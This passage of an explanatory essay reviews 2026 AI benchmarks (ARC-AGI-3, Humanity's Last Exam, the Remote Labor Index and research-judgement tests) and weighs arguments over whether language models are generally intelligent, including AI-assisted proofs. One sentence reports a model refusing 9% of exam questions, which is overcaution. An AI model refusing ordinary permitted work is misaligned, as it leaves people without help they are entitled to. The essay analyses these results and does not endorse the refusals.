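Here $a$ is the number of moves the model made, and $h$ is the human baseline, roughly the median among the people who completed that level. A model that makes 20 moves where people need 10 gets 25%. A model that beats the baseline can earn somewhat more than 100% on a level, which helps offset levels where it needs more moves. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third. The score counts only moves, not the time the model spends thinking between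 them.

Four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. The scoring formula makes their performance look worse than it is. A model that finished only the first level of every game, using three times as many moves as a human, would score about 0.7%.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. GPT-6 scored 99.95% at the start of September.

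GPT-6's score depends on what it can keep from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two set-ups. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it writes. With OpenAI's adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and software condenses the conversation when it gets long. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 98.6% with the adapter. The launch scores came from something close to the standard set-up, so the fairest comparison for the 0.5% at launch is 62.7%.

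The higher score seems fairer for comparing the model with people, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and the adapter gives the model something similar. ARC Prize believes, though, that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a model had worked out the rules of a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people, even in games they eventually solved. In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for the games, such as "retract10 to2" for a planned change to one of the coloured mechanisms.

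It was much less efficient with money. Running the 55 games in this part of the test with the adapter cost at least $17,000, or more than $300 per game. The human testers cost about $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they solved.

Practice could explain some of the rise. *ARC-AGI-3* reports signs that puzzles from the first two versions were in training data. For example, Google's Gemini 3 used the right colours for the numbers in an ARC puzzle without being told which number stood for which colour. Even without the original puzzles, a developer can have a model write millions of similar ones, check its own solutions and train on the successful reasoning. To make such practice harder, the foundation keeps most of the games in version 3 private and designed them to differ from the 25 public ones.

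A company could still have trained its model on thousands of similar games it made itself, and no one could tell from the score. That would make the result less impressive, but not worthless. Many of the human testers had presumably played video games too, and people who learn a new game quickly because they have played many others are still adapting to it.

Scores on the second version are a poor guide to scores on the third:

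| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are two points apart on the puzzles and 70 points apart on the games. Differences in set-up may explain part of this. Even so, someone who saw only the puzzle scores would think the two models were about equally good at unfamiliar tasks.

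ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim the model is an AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of what people have to adapt to. A new employee may also have to discover the rules for herself, but they can change while she is learning them, and she may get no clear signal that she has succeeded.

### Translating into an invented language

In ARC's games, a model has to discover the rules. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested whether models can follow rules that are described to them but conflict with how text is usually written. In its strongest form, the "stochastic parrot" view is that language models only reproduce superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together.

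The researchers invented languages, described them in English without example sentences, and asked models to use them. They gave the languages features that are rare or unknown in real ones. They also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 typical phrases from their tasks and answers. Only one appeared, in unrelated contexts.

One experiment used letter pairs that hardly ever occur in English. All the models wrote stories under three conditions. These are GPT-4o's results:

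| Instruction | Typical share of rare letter pairs in the story |
|---|---|
| Write a story in English | 0% |
| Look at this list of rare pairs, then write a story in English | 0.2% |
| Write a story in a new language built from these pairs | 57% |

If the model had only repeated what was in its context, the second and third stories would have contained similar numbers of rare pairs.

In another experiment, models had to add an irrelevant verb, marked with the ending *-qw*, to every main verb. When the instructions stressed that the two verbs must be unrelated, their meanings became less similar in every model. This goes against a strong pattern in English, where neighbouring verbs are usually related.

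Translation was the hardest task. In one exercise, the first language marks the past, present and future with *-qw*, *-jx* and *-kz*, while the second uses *-jx*, *-kz* and *-qw* for the same tenses. A translator who copied the endings would get every tense wrong. There were about 15 such rules. The best model, a version of Qwen that reasons before answering, sometimes produced exactly the right translation.

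A second exercise had about 17 rules and used numbers and punctuation marks instead of letters. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the correct answer, Qwen typically scored 0.65, GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored zero. So most of these models could follow unfamiliar rules only when the text looked somewhat like ordinary language.

Zimmerman and colleagues aimed to show only that models can follow such rules at all, and they did. Their result refutes the strong parrot theory, because a system limited to familiar word patterns could not have produced those translations. The study can't show how well current models adapt, because the researchers chose older ones, partly for their simpler or better documented workings. Its hardest exercises would also be difficult for people.

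### Exam questions and freelance projects

The questions in Humanity's Last Exam have definite answers, and a model's score is the share of questions it gets right. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests models on paid work, using 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and data analyses. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours.

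A model gets the client's brief and files, and three human graders then compare its work with the freelancer's. It succeeds only if most of them think that a reasonable client would accept the work and that it is at least as good as the original. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives both scores for four models:

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | 41.3% |
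| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 20.8% |

Opus 5.5's exam score seems solid. In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis independently gave it 68% on HLE-Diamond, a refined, 1,000-question version of the exam.

Fable 5.2 came top on both tests, but a client could not have predicted the size of its lead at work from the exam scores. It beat Opus 5.5 by less than seven points on the exam but completed almost twice as many projects. Among the other three models, Opus 5.5 had the highest exam score and GPT-6 Astra the lowest, yet they did about equally well at work. If all 240 projects counted, Opus 5.5 completed 51 and Astra 50.

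The scores of 74.2% and 41.3% are on different scales, so the difference between them doesn't measure the gap between exams and work. An exam question requires one right answer, whereas a single bad flaw can make a whole project fail. If a project had three parts and a model got each part right 74% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete only 41% of such projects. That figure is close to Fable 5.2's score by coincidence, but the effect is real. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of professional tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon has an overall score of 77.4% but passes only 45.9% of the tasks.

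The tests also differ in what 100% means. Hardly anyone could answer more than a small part of Humanity's Last Exam, because nobody is an expert in so many fields. On the Remote Labor Index, the original freelancer's work is the standard, so it would score 100% by definition. A second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes do worse and fail. Without knowing how often that happens, we can't say how close 41.3% is to a typical professional's score.

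Safeguards can also affect exam scores. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam despite refusing 9% of the questions.

It makes more sense to follow each test over time:

| Date | Best score reported on Humanity's Last Exam | Best score on the Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 8% | |
| February 2025 | 26% | |
| October 2025 | | 2.5% |
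| July 2026 | | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | 74.2% | 41.3% |

The 8% comes from the exam's paper, by Phan and colleagues. They had rejected questions that the models of the time could answer, which partly explains the low starting score. The 26% is the score of OpenAI's research assistant, as McKenna (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s deep research can complete 26% of Humanity’s Last Exam*.

On the index, models went from 6 completed projects to about 99 in just over a year. The models improved, but the test setup also changed. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which gives the 15.8% figure, reports that models now get up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent also criticises the work until it accepts the result or the money runs out.

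In Anthropic's table, which allows a cleaner comparison, the exam score rose by about 9 points from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, and the work score rose by 23. The gap between the two scores is narrowing quickly, but the best model still fails most of the projects.

Even a perfect score on the index would not mean that a model could do any remote job. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to clients or belonging to a team, and Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and largely self-contained. The selection does not always favor models, since it also excludes back-end programming, which was hard to evaluate on the graders' platform and is probably one of the things models do best.

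Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

### Good and bad at the same profession

The Center for AI Safety found that models' success rate on the index did not fall as the projects got longer. A client therefore can't assume that a model that can do a forty-hour job can also do a similar two-hour one, as they usually could with a human freelancer. In mid-2026, models still couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours.

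The same unevenness appears within AI research. *Research acceleration* (2026) describes OpenAI's aim to build an automated AI researcher. In a follow-up in November, OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed the tasks its researchers gave them in October. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded without help 46% of the time, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

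These figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If researchers gave agents only the easiest monitoring jobs but a wide range of coding jobs, the difference would look larger than it is. Agents also needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to OpenAI's September figures as reported by Fortune (2026).

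The results of two tests of research judgement contrasted even more sharply. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 work on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Compared with the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 human experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power.

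*TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. The best model agreed with the experts' verdicts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored about the same as chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored worse.

With only 92 pairs of proposals, someone guessing at random would usually score between about 40% and 60%. The best model's score was therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and Astra's may be bad luck. Still, a model with judgement as good as the experts' should have scored clearly higher.

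A model that picks a poor experiment in TasteVal sees the disappointing result and can try something else, but in TASTE it has to judge an idea before anyone has tried it, and the only standard is what experts think. Someone who knew only the TasteVal result might reasonably have put a model in charge of choosing a safety team's projects, though that choice would probably have been safe only with a human researcher.

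### Why the remaining jobs fail

Many of the early failures at freelance work were crude. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues found that about 36% of the models' submissions were incomplete and 18% contained corrupted files. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The researchers traced many of the failures to missing abilities, especially the ability to check work that has to be seen, heard or played. For example, a model that can't look around its own 3D building won't notice that the windows change between views.

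In other cases, the model had the ability but lacked the right tools or information. On one of ARC's games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with software that researchers at Duke University had written to help it, so it could evidently already see the grid and press the keys. On another game it scored 0% with or without the software, so something else caused that failure. Missing information might also explain some of Epoch's results, since employees know a great deal about their organisation that a brief leaves out.

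Developers may also be unable to train models well on work that is hard to grade. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models do well wherever they know enough about a subject and have an exact way to check answers during training. For example, a computer can check a program by running it, but it can't easily tell whether a client would like an engagement ring.

Grading these projects can be hard. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human graders, but the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human graders accepted only 6.3%. So people had rejected at least 65% of the work that the judge accepted. One of GPT-5.5's projects included an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice. A developer that used such a judge in training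 would mostly be rewarding bad work.

This explanation fits the contrast between TasteVal and TASTE, but not some other results. Logos and advertisements have no exact answer either, yet they were among the first freelance jobs that models did well. The code that serves models to users should be easier to check than a logo, but OpenAI's agents failed at it three times out of four.

The causes of a model's failures matter to an employer because some causes are much easier to fix than others. If a model fails because it hasn't seen the firm's old contracts, the employer can give it the contracts. If it fails because it can't tell a good research proposal from a bad one, more documents may not help, and the employer will need a person to judge the proposals.

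## Does the whole body of evidence show that language models are generally intelligent?

Someone can accept that language models fail at many jobs and still think they are generally intelligent, since people fail at many jobs too. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) defend this view in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*. They rely on the evidence as a whole, from everyday conversation to olympiad mathematics, rather than on any single exam, and argue that it would convince us of general intelligence if it came from a person.

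### The argument in five steps

Chen and colleagues start from an informal definition: a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It needs breadth, which means abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, which means strong performance in each. They think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that people can recognise clear cases without one. Humans have general intelligence, for example, and pocket calculators don't. The argument then runs like this:

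1. Individual humans have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human way of thinking or superhuman ability.
3. We infer general intelligence in other people from what they say and do.
4. The best language models now do things that we would take as strong evidence of general intelligence in a person.
5. So the best explanation is that these models have general intelligence too.

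Goldfeder and colleagues would stop at step 1, because they doubt that even humans are truly general. Chen and colleagues set that view aside.

For step 4, they use three increasingly demanding levels of evidence, which Johnson summarises:

| Level | What counts as evidence | Had models reached it by February 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
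| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed |

A machine passes the Turing test if people who exchange written messages with it can't tell it from a human. In March 2025, other researchers at the same university found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. Chen and colleagues don't require the superhuman level, because very few people reach it.

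This argument is stronger than the exam inference because different kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. A charming style can fool the judge of a conversation, but it won't help a model solve an olympiad problem. Heavy practice in mathematics might explain the olympiad medal, but it wouldn't help much with writing a short story.

However, extra results add little if one cause could explain them all, as with a series of exam passes. The evidence is also less varied than it looks. Talking, solving olympiad problems and writing stories are very different activities for a person, but a language model does all three by producing text within one session, and developers train models for all three. None of them shows whether a model could learn a job over several months.

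Some of the evidence also came from different systems. GPT-4.5 did well in the Turing test, while a version of Google's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These results don't show that either system could do both. In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one reader asks what "it" refers to when people ask whether it is intelligent. Combining evidence from different systems was a bigger problem in February than it is now. Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, does well both on expert questions and in unfamiliar games.

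### Did the definition lose its second half?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI as high scores on tests. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence, including in unfamiliar situations. Companies can train models for tests. They argue that even the Turing test is easy to exploit, citing Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed it by fooling gullible judges with superficial tricks.

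Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that adaptation was part of the older idea of general intelligence, including in Legg and Hutter's measure. They also appeal to *A Definition of AGI*, but it supports them less well because it gives adaptation very little weight.

The definition that Chen and colleagues use doesn't mention adaptation, although some of their evidence shows it. Olympiad problems are new every year, so a model can't solve them by recalling the answers. Results since February have also helped their case, because GPT-6.2 can now complete games that come without instructions. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also said that models rely on people to set their tasks and correct their work. That is still often true, and the best model fails most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

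Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite a forecast that AI automation will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. But productivity depends on how many firms adopt a technology and how well they use it, as well as on what it can do, so even a very capable system would add little if few firms used it.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that behaviour is a poor guide to the process that produced it. In a classic 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from those without, and could then do the same with photographs they had never seen. This doesn't show that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people, but the way to find out that they couldn't is to give them other tasks and see them fail. The experiment is a good reason to test many kinds of behaviour, which Chen and colleagues say they are doing.

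### Right answers from a table

Maudlin makes an older objection in the comments at Daily Nous, using the example of a look-up table. The table would list every message a person could type, with a good reply next to each one. It could therefore do any task that involves only typing, but Maudlin says only the people who filled it in were intelligent.

The table would have to be absurdly large. Suppose that, at any point in a message, about 100 different words could sensibly come next. The number of possible 40-word messages is then:

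$$100^{40} = 10^{80}$$

That is roughly the number of atoms in the visible universe. A training set of ten trillion words has only 10¹³ words, so a language model can't be a table of this kind. It must have some way to produce good replies to messages that nobody has stored.

The objection still works against the definition, because a definition should also be correct for imaginary machines. Chen and colleagues could fix the definition by adding that a generally intelligent system must not simply look up ready-made answers, a condition that language models would meet.

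Maudlin thinks language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. This assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute. The table shows that some processes with good outputs involve no intelligence, but it can't show that the process inside a language model is one of them.

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, argues that computers can only simulate intelligence, because they respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. He compares this to a conjuror's trick. However good the trick looks, we know it isn't magic because we know that conjurors use sleight of hand. Since we already know how computers work too, he rejects the idea that general intelligence and simulation are rival explanations to weigh against the evidence.

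The comparison with conjuring works for some activities and not for others. A conjuror who seems to saw a woman in half hasn't done it, whereas a calculator that seems to multiply two numbers has produced the real product. Feser thinks intelligence is more like sawing than multiplying because it requires a grasp of meaning. But the loose definition requires only performance and adaptation, so a machine could satisfy it without grasping meaning. One of Feser's readers points out that computers that could do every human job would have massive consequences whether or not they were "really" intelligent.

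Salvaggio (2026) makes a narrower objection in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. Engineers optimise language models to produce text that looks thoughtful, so he considers it circular to treat such text as evidence of thought. When a model passes the bar exam, he would say only that it behaves *as if* it knows the law.

Salvaggio makes an exception for programming. Code either runs or doesn't, so a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. His objection is strong against the Turing test, because developers train models on human writing and then reward the replies that people prefer. It is much weaker against mathematics, because the style of a proof doesn't affect whether it is valid.

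### Which human abilities count?

Some critics say that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues call this an anthropocentric bias. They argue that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it had no body and spoke to us by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence.

Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, thinks the definition has shifted. Chen and colleagues first defined general intelligence by what a human can do, which is itself an anthropocentric standard. The alien can't control its movements as humans can, so it may be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent in that original sense.

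They could answer that controlling a body isn't a cognitive task. That would remove the inconsistency, but the verdict would then depend on a list of cognitive tasks that they don't provide. Feser notes that if "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence", the definition is circular. The domains they mention, including science and creative work, all have many tasks that a system can do entirely in text.

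The choice of list can decide the result. Suppose we list 100 things that ordinary adults can do, and 30 of them involve moving around or handling objects. A text-only model that does everything else on the list scores 70%, which is well short of "almost all". If we remove those 30 tasks on the grounds that they are not cognitive, the same model scores 100%.

LeCun would keep them on the list. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes his complaint that no car can yet drive itself everywhere a person can, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. He also complains that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do. One reader replied that driverless cars already carry passengers. Those cars may drive very well, but they don't widen the range of what Claude or ChatGPT can do, any more than a good chess program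 does.

Chen and colleagues also deny that general intelligence requires a system to have its own goals. They accept that models normally act only when a user gives them a task, and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. Will Conner, a third commenter at Daily Nous, thinks they dismiss the requirement too quickly. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals when its situation changes.

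The oracle is a good answer if range is what matters, since something that answered every question correctly would have an enormous range. It is a worse answer if adaptation is what matters, because adapting can mean acting without being asked. When an office's main supplier goes bankrupt, for example, a good manager notices and decides what to do before anyone asks her. Waiting to be asked may not be a permanent limit of language models. A commenter at Leiter Reports suggests that companies avoid letting models develop their own goals because they want their products to be predictable.

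### Do critics ask too much of machines?

Chen and colleagues say that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have for language models. This is true, but it doesn't show that critics are biased. As Maudlin argued with his example of imitation fruit, it is reasonable to want more evidence about something when we can't take its origin for granted.

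Critics can more fairly be accused of bias when they treat mistakes as proof that language models lack general intelligence. Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state falsehoods confidently. Chen and colleagues reply that humans also have false memories and cognitive biases, and often assert them confidently. A single confident mistake therefore can't rule out general intelligence in models without ruling it out in people too.

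People and models may still differ in how well they know when they are likely to be wrong, which an exam that marks only the final answer would not measure. A commenter at Daily Nous observes that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her own knowledge runs out. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of various news sources. The people and the models often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to stay confident.

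Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, accuses sceptics of a different kind of unfairness. They say they will reconsider their views when AI achieves a particular thing, but when it does, they say nobody ever doubted it could and name something else.

Sceptics sometimes have a good reason to change the test, as they did when narrow programs mastered chess and Go. But a sceptic who changes the test should say in advance what result would change her mind. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) leaves little room for such a result. It argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics can't adequately model the systems that developers would need to model. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) leaves more room. It argues that benchmarks don't test everything general intelligence requires, and examines whether the current kind of model could meet each requirement.

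### Proofs that nobody had found

At the start of 2026, sceptics had good reason to play down what AI had done in mathematics. Language models had solved several problems from a famous list by Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, citing the mathematician Terence Tao, attributed this mainly to rapid search and recombination of existing techniques. They also said that some Erdős problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than deep. A paper quoted at Leiter Reports said that the right expert could easily have found its AI-assisted solutions, and noted that four earlier solutions announced as new were already in the literature.

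Later results are much harder to dismiss. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* lists the main ones. In May, an OpenAI model resolved a better-known Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. In October, the company released hundreds of results at once. Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, reports that some of these papers later needed correction or withdrawal. She also quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that one of the proofs would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

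On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It says where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how many primes there are up to a given size. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) quotes the organisations behind Lean and its main library, which declared full confidence in the proof a day later.

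No model can memorise a proof that nobody has found. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had shared a long draft with colleagues months earlier, but it takes a different approach and is far from ready. Sceptics can't explain the proof with a look-up table either, because somebody would have had to know the proof already to put it in the table.

Recombination is harder to rule out, since the proof builds on older work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a letter in which Alpöge calls the proof a descendant of Stepanov's argument for a simpler version of the problem. But human mathematicians also build on older work. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is mere recombination, then so is most of mathematics, and recombination doesn't distinguish models from people.

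According to the letter, Alpöge had a toy version of the problem in which two quite different ideas worked together, and he guided the search for a realistic setting where they might do so again. Claude then increasingly took the lead. Among other things, it suggested chaining together about √X copies of a construction called a theta lift when counting primes up to X, which means about a thousand copies for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

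Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but argues that it doesn't mean AGI has arrived, because Claude needed a human to guide the process. This standard is too strict, because hardly any human could have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone, and Chen and colleagues are surely right that general intelligence doesn't require it. But Alpöge's part in the work makes it harder to tell how much Claude could have done without an expert.

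The proof is much weaker evidence about range. Marcus had written in October that OpenAI's unreleased system might be a real step towards AGI, or might just exploit the fact that computers can check proofs, "with no generality whatsoever" (Marcus, 2026, *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*). Developers can't train models as easily on work that is hard to grade, and Understanding AI says models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

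Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to extend to any task that developers can test with a definite result. If he is right, models will become very good at many tasks, including parts of AI research, but they might still not be very good at planning weddings.

The proof is better evidence of adaptation, since training could not have supplied the answer. But developers have trained models intensively in mathematics, so the proof shows originality in a familiar subject. To find out how well a model copes with an unfamiliar context, we would have to test it in one.

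### Range, adaptation and the verdict

The verdict depends on which part of the loose definition someone cares about most, and on how they interpret it:

| What matters most | Most relevant evidence | Are the best models generally intelligent? |
|---|---|---|
| Range in tasks done with text | Conversation, expert exams, programs, proofs | Yes |
| Range in everything ordinary adults do | Failures at paid work, inability to do physical tasks | No |
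| Adaptation within one session | Unfamiliar games, new mathematical problems | Probably |
| Adaptation over months or years | Parameters that normally stay fixed after release | Not shown |

*Turing cycles*, a philosophical blog post about the *Nature* article, reaches a similar conclusion. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the question in the article's title is yes in one sense and no in another.

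Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* made the case for range before Chen and colleagues did. It compares language models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow, unreliable and hard to use. ENIAC was still the first general-purpose electronic computer, because people could program it for many kinds of calculation. The comparison is a good reason not to require a general system to excel at everything. But ENIAC's users could reprogram it for each new kind of problem, so its generality didn't depend on prior learning.

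Chen and colleagues are least convincing about learning. Critics point out that a child learns a concept from a few examples, whereas a language model needs vast amounts of data. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. That is true as long as both keep playing chess. But if the rules changed so much that both had to start again, and they learned at the same speeds as before, the fast learner would be a master again in a year and the slow one would need another ten.

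Language models can now learn the rules of an unfamiliar game in one session, so the comparison to a slow chess master doesn't describe everything they do fairly. They normally lose what they learned when the session ends, unless someone saves it. A better test would be to give a model an office job for a year without retraining it, let it keep any notes it writes, and compare its improvement with a trainee's.
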